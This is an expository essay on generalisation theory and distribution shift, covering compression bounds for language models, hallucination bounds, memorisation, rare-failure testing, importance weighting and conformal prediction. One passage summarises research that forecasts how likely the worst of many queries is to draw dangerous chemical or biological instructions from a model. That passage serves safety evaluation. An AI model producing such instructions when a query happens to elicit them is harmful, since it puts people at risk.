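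Much of this dispute depends on whether the bound is supposed to certify a model or explain its success. To certify a trained model, we can fix a compression method, train the model, measure the file and apply the formula, assuming nothing about the data except that they are i.i.d. To predict before training that a large network will succeed, we also have to assume that the data contain regularities which that method can compress. Wilson defends this assumption with evidence that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simple patterns, but it doesn't follow from the bound. Every bound here concerns P alone, so whether simplicity is also a reason to expect success outside P is a separate question.

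### Text, where the examples are not independent

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by treating whole documents as the examples. The words within a document can depend on each other in any way, as long as the documents are independent draws. The loss, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each token given the model's predictions, has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. So they also mixed each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, which sets a minimum probability for every token and therefore a maximum loss.

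This produced the first better-than-chance guarantees for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be extremely compressible. According to the follow-up paper, the compressed models that met the guarantee wrote ungrammatical text.

In that paper, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead and replace the i.i.d. inequality with one for martingales. A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. To construct one from text, take the model's loss on each token and subtract the loss that was to be expected given the preceding tokens. What remains averages zero at every position, however strongly the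 tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality then limits the total in much the same way as Hoeffding's limits a sum of independent draws. For m tokens and a loss with range Δ, the result is

average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

They applied this to models as large as LLaMA2-70B, compressed to between two and four bits per parameter, with a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. A rough calculation shows why this can work. At two bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 billion bits, and the square-root term is about 0.20. If uniform guessing makes up a tenth of each prediction and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the range of the loss is about 18 bits, so the guarantee is about 3.6 bits above the training loss. Random guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so the guarantee is loose, but it still rules out performance as bad as random guessing if the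 training loss is below about 11.4 bits.

The average on the left of the inequality is the model's expected loss if every context from the training data were kept and only the next token were drawn again, which is different from its expected loss on new text. At the start of a sentence, many continuations are possible, so the new token can differ from the one the model was trained on. If the context leaves only one possible continuation, the new token is always the same as the old one, and the expected loss equals the training loss. The same would happen with a burst of identical camera frames, since the score on the first frame determines the scores on the others. The martingale inequality would still hold, but for the later frames it would compare the training error with itself.

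Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover new contexts, but argue that it is still informative. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other datasets. This is weak support, since almost anything that improves steadily with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy in a single family of models. Wilson also cites Finzi and colleagues (2025) to support his claim that compression bounds are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. That would connect the theory to a pattern people already use to plan training, but the guarantee would still not cover text from a different source.

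### Doing without the i.i.d. assumption

All of these results treat the data as draws from a probability distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify i.i.d. sampling, even in principle. Data can count against the assumption, for instance by showing a trend over time, but no finite dataset can confirm it, because the same data could have come from a source that changes right afterwards. They also complain that people use the phrase "out-of-distribution" to explain both failure and success, even though no one can observe the distribution.

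Their alternative begins with two finite datasets, one used to fit the model and one used to evaluate it, and bounds the error on the second without any probabilities. The clearest case is a method that fits its training data exactly and, of all the models that do so, returns the one with the smallest norm (a measure of the size of its weights). For linear models and many of their generalisations, they show that

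mean squared error on the new data ≤ D² × (‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖²)

Here f_old is the smallest model that fits the old data and f_both is the smallest that fits both datasets. D measures how far the new inputs are from combinations of the old ones.

For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0). A new example has input (0.8, 0.6) and target 1.1. The model predicts 0.8, so the squared error is 0.09. The new input lies 0.6 away from the line through the origin and the first input, so D² is 0.36. Fitting both examples requires weights (1, 0.5), which raises the squared norm from 1 to 1.25. The bound is therefore 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, which equals the squared error.

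Raginsky and Recht bring in the i.i.d. assumption at the end, to show when the bound is small. With m training examples, the expected error on a new one is at most a constant times the expected rise in squared norm from adding one more example. The rises from m = 1 to n add up to the final squared norm, which cannot exceed that of a model that fits everything. The average of these expected errors therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n. A similar argument for support vector machines (classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes) gives a guarantee with the best possible rate, even though the first part of the argument holds for any dataset that such a classifier can separate.

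This makes the argument clearer by separating what follows from the geometry of the data from what depends on chance. It still requires an assumption about the future. D depends only on the inputs, so we can calculate it for new data without labels, but the norm of f_both depends on the new labels. To use the bound in advance, we have to assume that a fairly small model fits the old and new data together. This assumption is as hard to verify beforehand as i.i.d. sampling, although we can check it once the labels arrive. Raginsky and Recht accept that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their method also does not extend easily to PAC-Bayes bounds.

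The i.i.d. assumption is worth keeping for estimating a finished model's error on a fixed collection of data, because people can sometimes make it true by sampling at random. Suppose an organisation has an archive of a million images and a model that has seen none of them. It picks 10,000 images at random, labels them and measures the model's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the result is within 1.4 percentage points of the model's error on the whole archive with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the archive is full of near-duplicates and trends over time, because the randomness comes from the picking and not from whatever produced the images. Picking without replacement makes the draws slightly dependent, but Hoeffding showed that the inequality still holds. Lotfi and colleagues rely on the same point, that independence depends on how one samples from a set and not on what the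 set contains.

Random splitting works in the same way. The training and test examples are both random picks from one dataset, and the guarantees hold for that dataset whether or not nature is random. They do not extend to data the model is later used on, such as images the camera takes next year, because those images had no chance of being picked. For them, the i.i.d. assumption is again a claim about the world, and no procedure applied to the archive can make it true.

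## Judging rare cases and scarce examples

Even when every example comes from P, a large dataset can contain very few of the cases that matter. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows a deer lying down in fog. A random dataset of n images contains no such image with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^n, which is about 37% for n = 100,000. A million images will contain about ten. If a model gets one of those ten wrong, the Wilson interval for its error rate on them runs from about 2% to 40%, even if the million images give a precise estimate of its overall error.

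One rare condition hardly affects the overall error rate, but there may be thousands of them. If there are 10,000 kinds of unusual image, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, together they make up 10% of all images. A dataset of 100,000 images will lack about 3,700 of these kinds, so about 3.7% of future images will be of a kind that the dataset does not contain. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. A distribution has a long tail when many rare kinds add up to a substantial share.

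### Estimating the share of unseen cases

In practice nobody has a list of the kinds that a dataset lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass without one, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds that appear exactly once) / n

In the example, about 3,700 kinds appear exactly once among the 100,000 images, so the estimate is 3.7%, as it should be.

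To see why this works, take a kind with probability p. It is absent from the dataset with probability (1 − p)^n, so it contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. Summing each over all kinds gives the result, whatever the probabilities are.

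The argument requires i.i.d. draws and counts that include every repeat. Developers often remove duplicates from their training text, and after perfect deduplication every item appears exactly once. The formula would then give a missing mass of 100%, whatever the true value. The estimate also applies to future draws from P, so it does not cover cases that occur only under Q.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

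A model may still handle an unseen case correctly if it has learned a rule that covers it. For example, a person can work out 4,817 + 2,306 without having seen that sum before, but no rule gives them a stranger's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls facts like the birthday arbitrary, and uses the Good–Turing estimate to show how often a calibrated language model must hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods) about them.

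Calibration here means that statements the model generates with about the same probability also have about that probability, on average, in the training distribution.

The proof assumes that training documents are independent draws, contain only true statements and hold at most one fact each. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

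Suppose that the missing mass is 20%, so that a fifth of new documents state a fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model must then give unseen statements about 20% of its total probability. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

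The third term makes this bound useless for some kinds of fact, such as birthdays. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a version that replaces this term with 2/364 for birthdays and also covers models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a calibrated model should be wrong on at least about 20% of all birthday facts.

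That figure leaves out the sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. The guaranteed rate is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model does no worse than roughly the share of facts seen once, so nobody could raise the lower bound by much in this setting.

Calibration matters in practice because the usual training objective rewards it. If scaling up the probabilities of all the statements to which the model assigns high probability would reduce its training loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. But developers train models further after this first stage, and the later training can reduce both calibration and hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Other systems can avoid hallucination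 entirely, for example a program that looks up answers in a database and outputs "I don't know" when it finds none.

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data does not change this if the model keeps innovating. The database program avoids hallucination because its innovation rate is zero.

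The assumption about unseen statements is the weakest part of the argument. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes scientific discovery essentially impossible, since no evidence could make one new hypothesis more plausible than another. The paper adds a middle group of candidates that are more likely to be true than arbitrary statements but less likely than obvious ones. If a model proposes candidates that are each 10% likely to be true, it will on average make one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

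They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. The answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with a larger share of facts seen once led to more discoveries in both model families tested. If this holds more widely, removing those facts to prevent hallucination would also make a model less useful for research.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the original bound on facts about films. Miao and Kearns trained simple models that predict each item from the one before, using 10,000 statements per model. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the 50% rate does not contradict the bound. The result supports the direction of the relationship, but a forecast equal to the share of facts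 seen once would have been about twice the actual hallucination rate.

They also repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples, to make models overconfident about facts they had seen. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the drop in hallucination was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repeating examples would be an easy remedy, though it goes against the common practice of removing duplicates.

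Abstaining when uncertain reduces errors but can also discard many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model had an error rate of 25%. Reducing this to 5% by withholding uncertain answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because if a calibrated model gives every answer 75% confidence, its confidence scores can't be used to pick out the wrong ones. Kalai's group found the same trade-off with real models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

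### Why it can pay to memorise a single example

A learner that has seen only one example of a rare kind could fit it or treat it as noise. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that learners often have to fit such examples to get close to the lowest possible error. Feldman defines an algorithm as memorising an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to if the example were removed from the training set.

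Good's method estimates the share of future examples that belong to kinds seen exactly once as twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by n. In the dataset of 100,000 images, about 1,840 of the rare kinds appear twice, which gives 3.7%. A learner that ignores single examples could therefore lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy.

The answer would be different if the same 10% of images were spread over a million kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million. About 9,900 kinds would then appear once, but only about 50 would appear twice. Memorising all 9,900 single examples could improve accuracy by at most 0.1 points, because almost none of those kinds will turn up again soon. A learner cannot tell from one odd example which of these situations it is in. Feldman argues that with a long tail, enough of the kinds seen once will recur to make fitting their examples worthwhile.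 This is a practical reason to want the capacity that allowed networks to fit random labels.

Not everything a model memorises is useful. A mislabelled image is also unlike its neighbours, and the review *SoK* (2023) notes that the degree of memorisation alone does not separate such errors from valuable rare examples. Separating them requires checking whether the example helps the model on any test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports a later information-theoretic proof that learners must memorise single examples, but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. Memorisation may also have benefits that the calculation above leaves out. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine memorised rare features to handle combinations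 they have not seen.

### How accuracy depends on frequency

Early measurements showed that language models depended strongly on repetition in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that this relationship was causal. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Letting a model retrieve relevant documents reduced its dependence on repetition.

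*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. Each time a concept's frequency in the training data grew tenfold, accuracy on that concept rose by roughly the same amount. So if going from 10 examples to 100 adds five points, the next five points require 900 more examples, and the five after that require 9,000. Average accuracy was much lower on concepts that never appeared in the training data.

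These figures describe models that developers have since replaced, so they should not be used to predict what a current model knows. The arithmetic of collecting data still applies. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 images, finding 900 more examples by random collection takes about 90 million images. Looking for foggy mornings, or giving a language model a database to consult, takes far less work.

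### When a test finds no failures

People often test for a rare failure and find none. If the failure has probability p on each independent trial, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. We can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this is below 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, and since ln(20) is 2.996, the upper limit is about

3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure, or 460,000 for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

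Testers can often do better by collecting the rare condition on purpose. Suppose fog occurs in one image out of 10,000, and a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent foggy images. Its error rate in fog is then at most about 1%, so mistakes in fog affect at most one image in a million. Showing this with random images alone would take about 3 million of them, with no mistakes in fog. This method works only if the testers know how common fog is. The 300 images must also be typical of the fog the model will encounter, so they can't all come from one foggy morning.

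### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model produces its answers at random, so a query that led to a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of leading to a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They can calculate it from the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful text, but have to estimate it by sampling many times for a broader class of answers.

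These small chances add up. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. But often most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries, and the problem is to predict how effective the most effective one will be before anyone has seen it.

Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of different distributions come to resemble one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. Under this assumption, the score that one query in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n for large enough n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

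This means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose that in an evaluation, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. At the same rate, it falls to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

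They tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

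The forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A single forecast is therefore an unreliable basis for a release decision. With 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 in use, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the more accurate method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

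These forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, while a deployed model may receive billions. Since the line depends on only ten scores, a different random evaluation set can change it considerably. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested only that company's models. They drew the evaluation queries and the later queries from the same distribution, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

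### When the central limit theorem fails

The CLT still applies to an error rate when the data has a long tail of rare kinds, because each score is still 0 or 1. It can fail when scores have no upper limit, such as when they measure the damage each mistake does. Most mistakes may do almost no damage, while a few do more than all the others combined.

Suppose that for large x, the probability of a cost above x shrinks like x^(−α). Here α is the tail exponent, and smaller values mean heavier tails. If α is above 2, the variance is finite and the CLT applies. If α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The average still converges to the mean, by the law of large numbers, but more slowly than 1/√n, and its fluctuations do not follow a bell curve.

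The largest cost explains how fast the error in the average shrinks. Among n draws, the largest is typically about n^(1/α), since about one draw in n exceeds that size. It therefore contributes about n^(1/α − 1) to the average, and the total error shrinks at the same rate. For α = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as much data.

| Tail exponent | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
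|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |
| 1 (Cauchy) | does not shrink | no amount is enough |

The data may give little sign that the variance is infinite, because any finite sample has a finite standard deviation and the CLT formula still produces an interval. For example, if costs are at least 1 and have a tail exponent of exactly 1.5, the true mean is 3. A cost above 10,000 has a probability of one in a million, so 99% of samples of 10,000 contain none. If one occurs, it adds at least 1 to the sample average.

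Capping each cost makes the variance finite, so the CLT applies again, but it changes what the average measures. With a cap of 100, the mean falls from 3 to 2.8, and the missing 0.2 comes entirely from losses above 100. An insurer could still estimate the capped mean from ordinary claims, but would need a separate estimate, based on far fewer events, for the losses above the cap.

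## Detecting a change in the data and correcting for it

A model's performance on P, in both common and rare cases, may not carry over when the source of its data changes. How people can respond depends on which part of the distribution has changed and what they can observe at the new site, where unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful and correct labels scarce.

### Which part of the distribution changed

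Write x for an input and y for its correct label. We can split the probability of the pair in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of input x given label y. The standard name for a shift depends on which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift.** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The classifier that moved to a site with more night images is an example, as long as the same image would have the same correct label at both sites.
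- **Label shift.** P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A camera at a waterhole may record animals in 40% of its images and a camera beside a track in only 10%, though the animals look alike in both places.
- **Concept shift.** P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct label. This happens if the customer decides that domestic dogs no longer count as animals.

Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear in an image with an animal as in one without. The odds that the shape is an animal are 4 × 10/90 beside the track, or a probability of 31%, and 4 × 40/60 at the waterhole, or 73%. A correction that assumes covariate shift would treat this probability as fixed and get the wrong answer.

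Real data can also change in several ways at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a change in the population and a fault in the data can occur together, and that a method that allows for only one can misjudge how well the model performs.

### Testing for a change

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly come from the same distribution. This is easy for a single feature. If 30 of the first 100 images from a new site are night images, and the share under P is 9.1%, the count is about seven standard errors above the expected 9.1. For a numerical feature such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the threshold where the shares of old and new values below it differ most.

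An image has thousands of pixel values, and the change may be in a combination of them that nobody thought to check. One solution is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The classifier is trained on half of an equal mix of old and new images and tested on the other half. If both sets come from the same distribution, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 53% is evidence of a change. In the day-and-night example, a classifier that labels every night image new and every day image old is right on 90.9% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, or 60% overall.

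A statistically significant change in the data can have little or no effect on the model's accuracy. Suppose the share of night images rises from 9.1% to 9.2%. With a million new images, this difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so a test would detect it, but the change raises the classifier's error rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists this as a general weakness of tests that compare distributions without labels.

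The opposite failure, missing a harmful change, is worse, because unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift. If the labelling rule changes but P(x) stays the same, a test that uses only inputs is just as likely to raise an alarm as if nothing had changed. For example, if every correct label is reversed, a model's error rate rises from 5% to 95% with no change in the distribution of images. If the inputs change as well, a test may detect that, but finding out whether the rule also changed requires labels or an assumption about the rule.

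### Recognising single unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the related problem of deciding whether a single input comes from the training distribution. A system that could do this reliably could withhold predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This is difficult because the detector has to learn only from examples from the training distribution.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when OOD detection is possible in principle. They call it learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples from P, gets as close as we like to the best detector in its hypothesis class for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

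With no restriction on those pairs, they proved that it is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. This is because the two sources can overlap. If a foggy image could come from either one, the better decision depends on how often unfamiliar examples will appear, and the training data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues showed that detection can fail even without overlap, and even when the class has finite VC dimension, a condition that guarantees ordinary supervised learning. For fully connected neural networks without overlap, they found that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result gives little reason to expect success with a realistic amount of data. Fang and colleagues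 conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

A short argument leads to the same conclusion. For any detector, the unfamiliar data could consist entirely of inputs that it accepts as familiar. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the detector is then right at most half the time. *GradPCA* (2025) states a theorem of this kind, that for every detector there is some unfamiliar distribution on which it does no better than random guessing.

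In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability to try to explain why detectors nevertheless do reasonably well on benchmarks. Under the earlier, uniform definition, we can state in advance how many examples are enough for any distribution. In their non-uniform version, the number may depend on the distribution, and the algorithm determines when to stop.

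Even then, a lack of overlap is not enough to guarantee learnability. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of accepted numbers doesn't show which number is missing. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, so the counterexample also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that such classes would be learnable.

The positive results require geometric assumptions. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known, limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can bound in advance the number of examples needed. That number may be huge, because a box ten times as wide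 as τ in each of 20 directions contains 10^20 cells of width τ. They obtained similar results when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them has a density that changes smoothly.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This is plausible, but it would mean that a detector's score on one benchmark is evidence only about similar unfamiliar inputs.

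### Reweighting old data to match the new site

Detecting a shift does not tell us the new error rate. Under covariate shift, we can estimate it from the old labelled data. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. Then

error rate under Q = Σ Q(x) · e(x)

= Σ P(x) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · e(x)

The second line is an average over P, so we can estimate it from the old test examples by multiplying each score by the example's importance weight, Q(x)/P(x). Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this weighting in 2000 for fitting models under covariate shift, and it also works for testing them.

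In the day-and-night example, the weight is 0.30/0.091 = 3.30 for a night image and 0.70/0.909 = 0.77 for a day image. In a test on 10,000 images from P, the model should make about 273 mistakes on day images and 227 on night images. The weighted error is (273 × 0.77 + 227 × 3.30)/10,000, or 9.6%, which is the error rate at the new site. This calculation uses the new site's share of night images but needs no labels from the site.

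Weighting costs precision, because a few examples now count for more than the rest. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is about n divided by the average squared weight. Here that average is 0.70²/0.909 + 0.30²/0.091 = 1.53, so the 10,000 images count as about 6,500.

This formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the mistakes, but here night images have both the large weights and most of the mistakes. The standard error of the weighted estimate is therefore about 0.5 points, the same as about 3,400 labelled images from the new site would give. The weighted estimate is still far more precise than one based on the 100 labelled images that a customer might manage to collect.

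People rarely know P(x) and Q(x), but they can get the ratio from the classifier that tells old data from new. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new images and gives an image probability c of being new, that image's weight is c/(1 − c). A well-calibrated classifier whose only input is whether an image is dark will give night images c = 0.30/0.391 = 0.77, so their weight is 0.77/0.23, again about 3.3.

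### Why weights fail in many dimensions

The correction is easy with only two conditions, day and night. Suppose instead that the inputs have d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every mean is 0.5 higher at the new site. The weight for one feature with value x is exp(x/2 − 1/8), and its average square under P is exp(1/4). Since the features are independent, the average square of the full weight is the product of these averages, exp(d/4). The usable fraction of the data is the reciprocal, exp(−d/4).

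| Features | Usable fraction | Effective size of 10,000 examples | Best accuracy at telling old from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7,800 | 60% |
| 10 | 8% | 820 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 67 | 87% |
| 100 | about 10^−9 % | none | 99% |

No single feature has changed much, but the old data soon become useless for estimating an average under Q. The shift also becomes easier to detect, as the last column shows. If a classifier can separate old data from new almost perfectly, too few old examples resemble the new ones for reweighting to work well.

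Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how much data weighting needs in general. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the weight over examples from Q:

KL = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x) / P(x)]

They proved that a sample of roughly exp(KL) examples is necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much. With far fewer examples, weighting fails even on the simplest problem. The average weight under P is exactly 1, but the sample average will probably be well below 1 because the sample lacks the rare examples with enormous weights.

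In the normal example, KL is d/8. With 100 features, the requirement based on KL is exp(12.5), or about 270,000 examples, while the one based on the average squared weight is more than 70 billion. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the effective sample size to the chi-square divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two requirements differ so much because squaring lets a few rare, very large weights dominate the average, while taking logarithms reduces their influence. The KL requirement is never larger than the other, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

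The smaller number is only a threshold for rough accuracy. In this example, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 150 in either direction. The threshold also grows exponentially with the number of features, though with a smaller exponent.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the precision from the observed weights. If the largest weights are missing from the sample, the observed weights look well behaved and the effective sample size is reassuringly high. Checking that the average weight is close to 1 helps, unless the weights have been rescaled to average 1.

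We can avoid the problem by weighting only by a few features that affect the error, such as darkness. This keeps the weights moderate, but we then have to assume that the night images at the new site are no harder than those at the old site.

Weighting fails for kinds of data that P never produces. If 10% of images at the new site show snow and P never produces snow, computing the weight for those images would require dividing by zero, and the old data contain no snow images to weight. Suppose mistakes on the other 90% amount to 5% of all images. The error rate at the new site could then be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and more data from P would not narrow the range. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis excludes this case by assumption.

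### Correcting for a change in the mixture of classes

Label shift needs a different correction because the weights are ratios of label probabilities, Q(y)/P(y), and we cannot count labels at a site where we have none. In 2018, Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola showed how to estimate these ratios from the model's own predictions, even if the model makes many mistakes.

Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each correct label. Under label shift, images of each class look the same as before, so these rates do not change. Suppose that a model flags 90% of images with an animal and 2% of images without one, and that it flags 37.2% of all images at the new site. If q is the share of images there with an animal, then

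0.90q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.372

which gives q = 40%. The model misses 10% of the animals and wrongly flags 2% of the other images, so its error rate at the new site is 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%. At the old site, with animals in 10% of images, it was 2.8%. With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each possible answer, and solving them together amounts to inverting the matrix.

Solving for q requires dividing by 0.88, the difference between the two flagging rates. This difference is small for a poor model. If the model flagged 30% of images with animals and 20% of the others, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of flagged images would become an error of ten points in q. If the two rates were equal, the predictions would contain no information about q.

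With this method, one kind of shift can also look like another. Suppose animals still appear in 10% of images, but moving branches raise the rate of false flags from 2% to 10%. The model then flags 18% of images, and the equation gives q = 18%, nearly twice the true share. An estimate below 0% or above 100% would show that an assumption must be wrong, but this one gives no such sign. Labelling a few dozen flagged images would be a sensible check.

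### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

Sometimes it is enough for a model to give a set of possible labels that usually contains the correct one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model. It gives each of n labelled examples not used in training a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. For 90% coverage with n = 999, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

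If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The set therefore contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is, but a poor model gives larger sets.

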